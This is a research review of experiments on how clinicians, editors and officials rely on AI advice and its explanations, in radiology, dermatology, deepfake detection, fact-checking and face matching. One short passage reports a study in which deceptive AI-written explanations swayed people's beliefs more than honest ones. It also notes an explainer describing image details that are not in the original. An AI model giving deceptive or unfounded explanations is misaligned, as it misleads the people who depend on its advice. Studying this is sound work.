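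Some of this deference has little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. In another experiment, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six cases with a language model. Those who received suggestions containing deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

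### Boxes and similar images

An experiment with 220 US physicians compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays. Radiologists made up 132 of the group, and the rest practised internal or emergency medicine. Most of the 220 were still in training. Each read eight X-rays, looking at the image before seeing advice from a fictitious tool called ChestAId. The advice was wrong for two of the eight. One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly informed the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the tool had found the two similar.

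When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% for boxes and 26.1% for similar images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

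The measurable advantage of the boxes therefore came from leading physicians to accept correct advice. Over all eight X-rays, the group with boxes was right about 75.5% of the time and the group with similar images about 70.5%. A physician who followed the advice every time would have been right 75% of the time.

Physicians also spent less time on advice that came with a box, and they agreed with it more readily whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It would be hard to discover by asking the physicians, because they did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful.

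When the advice was right, the boxes helped radiologists only if the tool reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. The boxes were tighter when the reported confidence was high, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the confidence level from the effect of how tightly the boxes were drawn.

Radiologists produced the advice and both kinds of explanation, so neither kind had the faults of a real heat map method. No group received the advice without an explanation. The experiment can therefore show that the boxes had different effects from the similar images, but not whether either was better than advice alone.

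### Heat maps compared with the suggestion alone

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, included a group without an explanation. Radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammography examinations, and eight of the 30 suggestions they received were wrong. One group could see only a suggested BI-RADS category, a second could also open a heat map, and a third could open the heat map and a bar chart of how much features such as the patient's age and the shape of a mass had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps and chosen the values in the charts.

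The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. The project also had four groups that received every explanation. Three of these first watched a video about AI's strengths, weaknesses or both, but the videos made no significant difference either. Across all 92 radiologists, 78% of decisions were correct when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where one was available, usually before looking at the suggestion. They viewed the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. Each of the seven groups had only about 13 of the 92 radiologists, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

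The project also found that a radiologist's agreement with a suggestion was only weak evidence that the suggestion was correct. Decisions that agreed with the suggestion were correct 77% of the time, barely above the suggestions' overall accuracy of 73%.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the software added a SmoothGrad heat map, which averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of the image. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the heat map did not. Because the heat map came last, the final 0.8-point gain could have come from taking another look at the scan.

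A literature review can easily credit explanations with the effect of the AI's advice, as happened with this study. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They classify 23 of the 34 that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions as positive. One of their two main examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanations.

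Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the AI was wrong. Two found that they did, both using designs meant to make clinicians think harder, similar to cognitive forcing. One found no effect, and another had mixed results, with explanations raising confidence in both right and wrong predictions. The remaining two found harm. In one, researchers chose cases that the AI had misclassified, and clinicians went along with the AI on 86% of them. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed, although their trust in the system did not change significantly.

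Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. The 51 studies had a median of only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

### False alarms and missed cancers

When software searches an image for abnormalities, the mark it draws is both its advice and its explanation. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on scans of blood vessels in the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm, a mark on something harmless such as a loop in a vessel.

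When inexperienced radiologists used the software, the share of falsely marked places they rated as certainly free of an aneurysm fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell less for moderately experienced radiologists, from 60.0% to 46.7%, and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms when they used the software, up from 9 without it.

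In theory, marks like these make false alarms easier to reject. The results for very experienced radiologists partly support this, since the marks did not mislead them. But a mark makes checking easier only if the reader can tell a vessel loop from an aneurysm. The least experienced readers gained the most from correct marks, detecting every aneurysm instead of 69%, but wrong marks also misled them most easily.

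Two radiologists gave a different reason for going along with a mark, one that a better explanation would not remove. They said they would feel compelled to follow up the mark because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

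This is clearer evidence of harm than the baseline mammography experiment, because the same readers examined the same cancers both ways. It comes from only ten readers and a test set with an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to routine screening. Still, it suggests that readers treat unmarked areas as cleared by the software.

### Step-by-step reasons for scans

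Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came closest to testing the complete arrangement, with clinicians overseeing explanations written by a multimodal model. They had GPT-4 read the scans and text of each case and write its own explanations, and they kept its mistakes. The 101 US radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases, making 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

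Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and another saw GPT-4's diagnosis with at most a brief explanation. A third saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Compared with no assistance, the step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

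Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists judge when the model was wrong and override it. But their figures for how often radiologists followed the model's advice give little support to this conclusion, at least when step-by-step reasons are compared with a plain diagnosis.

| What the radiologists saw | Correct first diagnoses, out of 20 | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
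|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 15 | 90.1% with a correct explanation, 81.2% with an incorrect one | 25.0% with a correct explanation, 30.6% with an incorrect one |
| List of five | 13 | 87.7% with a correct explanation, 75.0% with an incorrect one | 63.3% with a correct explanation, 80.0% with an incorrect one |
| Step-by-step reasons | 16 | 90.8% with a correct explanation, 94.0% with an incorrect one | 30.4%, always with an incorrect explanation |

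Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons (30.4%) as with a plain diagnosis and an incorrect brief explanation (30.6%). They followed only 25.0% of the wrong plain diagnoses that came with a correct explanation, so if anything, the step-by-step reasons did slightly worse overall. When the step-by-step diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% if it did not. If they had checked the steps carefully, they should have followed the diagnoses with flawed reasoning less often.

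The model also got more cases right when it wrote out its steps: 16 of the 20, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One extra correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points if everyone adopted it, which would account for much of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they kept only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. The step-by-step reasons then had no significant advantage, though the researchers point out that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Second, they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The step-by-step group still did better than the plain one. Both results are compatible with a simpler interpretation, that the reasons led radiologists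 to accept a few more correct diagnoses but did not help them catch more wrong ones.

The reasons do look much better than the list, because radiologists followed up to 80.0% of the list's wrong first diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for others. But the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis in only four, so the two figures come from different sets of cases. In three of those seven, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. With so few wrong diagnoses, one unusually convincing mistake could change these percentages considerably.

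GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, though the best of those groups was more accurate than the radiologists who worked unaided.

The layout of an explanation can affect trust without affecting accuracy. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases from patient histories, test results and imaging features. A simulated AI explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Average trust ranged from 3.02 out of 5 for tables to 4.17 for highlighted text, but accuracy with these two formats was almost the same, at 96.8% and 96.4%. Participants chose from only three answers and were nearly always right, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on accuracy. It also had no group without an explanation.

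### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A cited source should be easier to check than a chain of reasoning, because the clinician can read the passage. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and then answers with citations. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. Most clinics would not have time for such a careful check, and recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing.

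Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Their average accuracy did not exceed CORA's.

Chanda and colleagues used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to separate useful changes of mind from harmful ones. Physicians switched to CORA's correct answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong. These figures differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

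| Situation | A source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted CORA's wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think that some of these sources covered the right disease or drug but did not contain the evidence needed to establish the answer. A physician who recognises the topic may not notice that this evidence is missing.

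The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, although this is still well below the interval for the 92.0% figure. The bigger problem is that the comparison is observational. The researchers didn't assign supportive or unsupportive citations at random, and the physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have read the source more generously, and the doubt would then explain both the rating and the change of mind.

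Physicians also had good reason to give weight to the sources. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Fok and Weld argued about reliance in general that a sensible policy can still fail in particular cases, and hospitals often hope that citations will expose those cases.

No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the sources, the answers or the chance to think again. The questions were also in text, though dermatologists rely heavily on looking at skin. A similar experiment with photographs would have to test whether physicians notice when a source is accurate but doesn't fit the picture.

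### The experiments side by side

The percentages below are the share of final diagnoses that were correct, unless otherwise noted in the table. The figure of about 93% for lung tissue was calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Task | Explanation | Comparison | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms | None, simulated AI | Levels of experience | 79.7% to 82.3% | 19.8% to 45.5% |
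| Guo and colleagues | Diagnosing lung tissue | None, real model | Same pathologists without AI | About 93% | 21.7% |
| Chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians | Diagnosing chest X-rays | Boxes or similar images, made by radiologists | The other explanation | Boxes 92.8%, similar images 85.3% | Boxes 23.6%, similar images 26.1% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Rating mammograms | Heat map, with or without a bar chart, made by a radiologist | Suggestion alone | 78% across all groups | 28% across all groups |
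| 35 neurosurgeons, described by Ud Din and colleagues | Reading brain MRI scans | SmoothGrad heat map | Prediction alone, and no AI | Right and wrong together: 88.5% with heat map, 87.7% with prediction alone, 82.5% without AI | Included in the figures for right advice |
| Kim and colleagues | Finding brain aneurysms | Marked regions from commercial software | Same radiologists without AI | Aneurysms found: 97% with AI, 88% without | False alarms that inexperienced readers rated certainly clear: 23.3% with AI, 63.3% without |
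| Eye-tracking experiment, described by Sánchez | Breast screening | AI prompts, absent for missed cancers | Same readers without AI | Not the focus | Median share of AI-missed cancers found: 39% with AI, 71% without |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosing CT and MRI cases | Step-by-step reasons or a list of five, from GPT-4 | Plain diagnosis, and no AI | Followed: reasons 90.8% to 94.0%, list 75.0% to 87.7%, plain 81.2% to 90.1% | Followed: reasons 30.4%, list 63.3% to 80.0%, plain 25.0% to 30.6% |
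| Chu and colleagues | Diagnosing lung diseases | Four layouts, simulated AI | The other layouts | Right and wrong together: 95.5% to 97.3% | Included in the figures for right advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions in text | Citations from a real system | Citations that did or did not seem supportive | Switched to the right answer: 76.9% if supportive, 34.0% if not | Kept their own right answer: 34.8% if supportive, 92.0% if not |

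## Experiments on judging photographs, video and news claims

An editor checking a picture has to find out whether a computer made or altered it and whether the caption gives the right date, place and event. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood becomes misinformation when somebody posts it as last night's flood. In *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) call this reuse of unchanged material one of the most common and easiest ways to mislead with pictures. They examined 9,255 claims from fact-checking databases and found that 28.7% contained images, video or audio, or needed them for the check.

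Detecting fake images and checking captions require different tools. A deepfake detector can correctly label the 2019 photograph genuine even though its caption is false. *MAD-Sherlock* (2024), a system that checks captions, instructs its model to assume that the image is real and unaltered. If an editor gave it a synthetic image of a flood, it would check the caption without testing whether the image was real.

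### Heat maps, lists of flaws and earlier copies

A detector's heat map shows the editor where to look. The editor may find a smear along the hairline, or may see nothing wrong, because some detectors rely on noise patterns in the pixels that people can't see. A written list of flaws is more specific. If it mentions a window reflection that doesn't match the street, the editor can check the reflection. But even when the editor confirms a flaw like this, or lips out of sync with the sound, the verdict could still be wrong.

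A retrieved earlier copy is evidence from outside the picture. If a news site published the flood photograph in 2019, the caption is false.

*INSIGHT* (Bagaria, 2025) describes a system that produces both a heat map and a list of flaws. The system enlarges a small image, uses Grad-CAM to find the regions that influenced a classifier's decision, and compares those regions with prepared descriptions of flaws, such as twisted limbs or repeating textures. A vision-language model then writes the explanation, and another model checks whether the image supports it.

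The written reasons have no influence on INSIGHT's verdict. When Bagaria removed the reasoning stage, the detection score stayed at 0.915 (0.5 is chance), while the score for explanation quality fell from 81.4 to 63.2. The reasons can also describe details that may not be in the original image. Some test images were only 32 pixels wide, yet the explanation for one of them, a synthetic street scene, describes a road texture that repeats about every 40 pixels. That can only refer to the enlarged copy, in which software has filled in much of the detail.

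INSIGHT was not tested with readers to see whether it helps people catch errors. The reported "user preference" of 88% for plain-language summaries came from a small language model standing in for users. Bagaria double-checked a fifth of the explanations and acknowledges that an outside evaluator would have been better. The automatic judge approved unsupported explanations in 7% to 12% of cases, depending on the images.

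### Deepfake videos before and after a model's prediction

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference on people and deepfake detectors. Participants watched ten-second videos of unknown actors and rated how likely each video was to be fake. Half the videos were deepfakes. Participants then saw the probability given by the winning model from a large detection contest, without an explanation, and could change their answer.

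The 304 recruited participants were right 66% of the time at first and 73% after seeing the model's prediction. The model alone was right on 80% of these 50 videos, but on only 65% of the contest's full test set. After participants saw its prediction, their accuracy rose 10.4% on the 40 videos the model judged correctly and fell 2.7% on the other ten.

That 2.7% probably understates the harm from wrong verdicts. The model gave even odds on seven of the 50 videos (14%), which would leave only three that it got wrong. On one of these, a blurry deepfake that it rated 28% likely to be fake, people became 18% less accurate.

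Two extra deepfakes, which Groh and colleagues analysed separately, had a similar effect. The model estimated a 2% chance that a video of Kim Jong-un was fake, and the share of people who identified it correctly fell from 56% to 34% after they saw this estimate. For a video of Vladimir Putin, the estimate was 8% and the share fell from 70% to 55%. Groh and colleagues suggest that people had done well on these videos because they could ask whether the leader speaks English or would say such a thing. The model lacked this kind of knowledge, which a political editor would also bring, and many people set it aside when they saw a high-confidence prediction. The typical participant spent three seconds on the second decision.

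*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) criticises the experiment for having no untreated group. Some people might have changed their answers on a second look even without the model. But three seconds leaves little time for a second look, and a second look would not explain why the answers moved towards the model's mistakes.

The starting accuracy of 66% may also overstate how well people judge videos outside the laboratory, because participants knew that half the videos were fake. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who had not been told to look for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time. An editor with no particular reason to doubt a clip may be closer to the lower figure.

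### Detectors that explain their verdicts

Several groups have since added explanations to deepfake detectors, but their evaluations mostly ask whether people like the explanations.

*LayLens* (2025) reports a survey of 15 people who each examined ten images using a tool that rewrites technical explanations in simpler language. They preferred the simpler version in 65.3% of cases, and 80% said the experience had made them more confident about spotting deepfakes in future. Every image was manipulated, so a person who called everything fake would have been right each time, and we can't tell from the survey whether the new confidence was justified.

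For *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three computer vision experts each rated ten of the system's descriptions and ten from an existing dataset. The researchers used only images that the system had classified correctly, to measure the quality of the explanations separately from detection. The raters therefore had no classification errors to catch.

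*XPlainVerse* (2026) is a benchmark of more than a million images. Its raters scored explanations on criteria such as convincingness, completeness and unsupported claims. The people who wrote its explanations knew that the image was edited and could consult the original, whereas a news editor with a suspicious picture has neither advantage. Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, built a contest on this benchmark. Entrants submit a verdict on each image with a detailed explanation for technical users and a simple one for everyone else. The contest scores the verdicts, the wording of the explanations and whether the explanations identify the altered objects, but not how many people a wrong verdict would persuade.

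None of these four evaluations reports how often people rejected wrong verdicts, or compares people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the verdict. The present evidence therefore does not show whether explaining a deepfake verdict helps an editor notice when the verdict is wrong.

Related experiments give some reasons for doubt. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) lists a study by Boyd and others in which training with feedback and AI guidance raised people's accuracy on fake faces from 51.9% to 65.2%. These figures cover only fakes, so they could have risen simply because people called more pictures fake. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people kept relying on plain "AI-generated" labels on images when some of the labels were wrong.

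Telling people the right answer may not help much if they can't see why it is right. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged whether videos with sound were deepfakes, received the correct answer for each one, and later judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set of videos and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. It rose because people missed fewer fakes; they mistook real videos for fakes about as often as before. About a fifth of the initially correct answers were wrong the second time.

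A detector that analyses both picture and sound could display a separate verdict for each. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a similar display on 240 people who judged used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and specifications. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the AI's assessments of the photographs and specifications agreed, although the advice was set to be right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made no difference to people's decisions. In a real detector, agreement between the two verdicts might be a useful sign that they are correct, but an editor would also need to respond to disagreement, which these participants did not do.

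### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

The evidence on written reasons is better for news claims in text, because some of these experiments separated right advice from wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to be hard to check. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), given the relevant passages, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

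Si and colleagues divided the workers into five groups of 16. The table shows each group's accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict and claims where it did not. The same split applies to groups that never saw that explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
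| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read the explanation were right 74% of the time, and people who read the passages were right 73% of the time. Those with the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for those with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help, a problem that can't be seen in the overall accuracy figures.

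These figures also show that a reader's agreement was only weak evidence that ChatGPT's verdict was right. The verdict had a 78% chance of being right before anyone checked it. That chance rose to about 83% if a reader accepted the verdict after seeing the explanation, and to about 86% if a reader reached the same verdict from the passages alone, even though readers with only the passages agreed with correct verdicts less often.

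Readers who caught a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, in which case readers would lose one of their better clues. Arguments for both sides prevented most of the over-reliance, but made readers less accurate where ChatGPT had been right. Adding the passages to the explanation did not help significantly and took the most time.

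In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), about 1,200 people rated headlines and trivia before and after feedback from GPT-3. Deceptive explanations changed their beliefs more than honest ones did.

A newer experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), had a milder result. It gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, people chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

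| Group | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. In all three groups, the verdicts people chose to use were right 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for all verdicts. So the explanations did no measurable harm here, but they didn't make people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones either.

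Warren and colleagues credit easy access to the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people with both sources of help had to read ten passages of nearly 200 words each, while Warren and colleagues provided two documents beside the verdict. The tasks also differed, since people who could answer "do more research" didn't have to commit to a judgment. Still, the last column of the table is a concern for newsrooms, because people who received a written reason were much less likely to read all the evidence behind it.

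Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants then took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An editor's main task is often to check who published a document and when.

### Photographs with headlines and captions

Fewer experiments combine pictures with news claims, and those that report accuracy tend to omit the comparison most relevant here. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 80 people discuss headlines and their images with an AI system. Some pairs were fabricated, and others were real but implausible, such as a photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. Participants' accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after three rounds of dialogue, then returned to 60% on new pairs without the AI.

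The AI was instructed to persuade people "based on ground truth", so it already had the correct answers about which pairs were real. The 90% therefore shows that people will accept good arguments for a correct verdict, and Si and colleagues' results suggest that they would also have accepted many arguments for a wrong one. The fall back to 60% suggests that people had adopted the AI's answers without learning how to check a picture.

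A preliminary test by Rani and colleagues is more useful for choosing a tool. They asked GPT-4o to judge headlines and images by looking for flaws such as odd hands, irregular teeth and inconsistent lighting. With only the image and headline, it was right in 35.7% of cases, partly because it declined to answer half of them. It was right in 71.4% when it also had a web search on the headline, and in 78.6% when it had the search but no image. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 cases, so the last two results could differ by a single case, but the benefit of searching is large.

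*MAD-Sherlock* comes closest to the editor's second task. Several copies of a vision-language model use summaries of news articles related to the image to debate whether a caption belongs with a genuine photograph. The system then explains its verdict. In the user study, each person judged ten photograph-caption pairs, read the system's explanations and could then revise their answers.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
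|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Academics | 60.7% | 79.3% |
| Others | 56.7% | 71.7% |
| System alone | n/a | 80.0% |

This is the only experiment described here with separate results for journalists, and none has results for professional fact-checkers. Nearly all the other results come from members of the public, often paid online workers, who lack an editor's training and cannot call the source.

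The journalists started ahead, gained the least and were the only group to finish above the system. That is encouraging, but the study does not report results separately for the system's right and wrong verdicts. The journalists' 82.2% could mean that they accepted every correct verdict but caught only about one in nine of the system's errors, or that they caught every error but rejected more than a fifth of its correct verdicts. No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the gain may also have come from the verdict alone.

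The system errs mostly by flagging photographs whose captions are true. On one benchmark that mixed true captions with photographs taken out of context, it caught 96.4% of the misused photographs, but 30% of its warnings were false alarms. An editor who trusted it would publish few miscaptioned photographs but would also drop many true stories.

### Why visible flaws lose value and origins do not

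A flaw is useful evidence that a picture is fake only if fakes have it more often than genuine pictures. Suppose 60% of fakes from an old generator have a visible flaw, and so do 5% of genuine pictures because of compression or bad light. If half of the incoming pictures are fake, one with the flaw has a 92% chance of being fake. A better generator might leave the flaw in only 6% of its fakes. A picture with the flaw would then have a 55% chance of being fake, even though the flaw looks the same to the editor and a written explanation would describe it in the same words.

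On Groh and colleagues' videos, people were 24.2 percentage points more accurate when a face flickered, and a generator that stops the flicker removes that help. People do badly without such clues. In *Is this real?*, participants judging synthetic face images did no better than chance and tended to call them real, though they did better on deepfake videos, where movement gave them more clues. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research in which unaided judgement was close to chance for images, audio and video in conditions like those online. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* points out that earlier studies mainly used older generators, so their accuracy figures are probably too high for pictures made in 2026.

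Detectors face the same problem. *Warning*, a study of synthetic speech, found that detectors separated real and fake clips perfectly when the clips resembled the detectors' training data. On unfamiliar material, they often labelled genuine speech fake and scored 25%, where chance would be 50%.

Tracing a picture's origin avoids this because it does not depend on how the picture looks. The 2019 flood photograph is genuine, so it has no flaws to find, but its earlier publication disproves the new caption. Finding an earlier version of a picture can also reveal an alteration, however well it was done.

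A search that finds no earlier copy of a picture does little to show whether it is real or AI-generated, because a newly generated picture and a photograph that a witness took ten minutes ago would both return nothing. The camera's record of time and place might distinguish them, but Groh and colleagues note that social media platforms strip this information from many files. *MAD-Sherlock*'s developers also warn that their system cannot establish whether the articles it retrieves are true, so a false story published early could be mistaken for the picture's origin.

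Retrieval improves the software's accuracy much more in some tests than in others. On one benchmark of captioned news photographs, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.7% to 86.0%, but on another it raised the accuracy of the full *MAD-Sherlock* system only from 84.8% to 85.2%. The retrieved page is useful to an editor even when it leaves the verdict unchanged, because the editor can open it, check the date and call the photographer.

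## Experiments with public officials and identity checks

Most experiments on how public offices check images concern the task of deciding whether an applicant's face and a passport photograph show the same person. An editor who doubts a photograph can search for an earlier copy, but this would rarely help an official comparing faces, because both pictures are usually genuine.

### Faces, scanned papers and aerial photographs

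Face-matching software turns each of two faces into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. It reports a match if the similarity score passes a threshold the office has set. *VerLM* (2026) describes a multimodal version, a vision-language model that decides whether two pictures show the same person and explains the differences between them in writing.

The EDPS recommends that software that reads applicants' documents in a benefits office should detect unclear cases, such as when income records conflict with the declared income, and pass them to a person.

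A tax office can compare aerial photographs with its property register to find undeclared buildings. The software outlines a shape and reports that the register lists nothing there. An official can quickly check whether the shape is an extension or a tarpaulin, but the register may be out of date.

None of the experiments below tested people on scanned documents or aerial photographs, so the evidence on images comes from faces.

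### How a verdict changes the reviewer's judgement

Matching unfamiliar faces is harder than most people expect. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, put the usual error rate at 20% to 30% even in good conditions. Specialist facial examiners do better, but other professionals with experience of the task sometimes perform no better than novices.

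*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports the standard early experiment on algorithmic verdicts. The researchers analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who compared 12 pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. In fact the researchers chose the labels so that each pair was labelled correctly for about half of these volunteers and incorrectly for the rest.

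| Label | Same-person pairs judged the same | Different-person pairs judged the same | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

People judged 25% of the impostor pairs to be the same person when the label wrongly said they were, compared with 17% when it correctly called them different. The labels made people readier to give the suggested answer (a shift in threshold) but did not measurably change their ability to tell faces apart (sensitivity), as in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces.

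The shift was fairly small, perhaps because the labels were no better than chance and volunteers could study the faces as long as they liked. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that labels had more influence when masks made the faces harder to compare.

Later experiments used more realistic advice. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) started with a real neural network that classified every pair of faces correctly, then reversed its answers on a few of the pairs that were hardest for it. They told participants that the altered system was right 97.6% of the time. Seeing its answers raised participants' average accuracy from 75.5% to 83.5%, still far below the system's own accuracy. When the system wrongly labelled two faces "same", accuracy on those pairs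 fell by 14.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points in a group that received no answers from the system. Only two pairs had this error, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports the same pattern across five experiments, in which people overturned correct answers and failed to correct wrong ones.

Hua and colleagues asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs before and after seeing the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. The published counts show that people switched to the system's correct answer 1,513 times and gave up their own correct answer for its wrong one 138 times. They still made about 2,120 wrong final decisions, whereas following every verdict would have produced 774.

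Participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% of its initial level after ten seconds of viewing and by about 45% after two or five, but the difference was not statistically significant. The faces disappeared before the system gave its verdict, so participants could not look again, as an official at a counter can, and could only weigh the verdict against their memory and confidence.

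### Similarity scores and marked features

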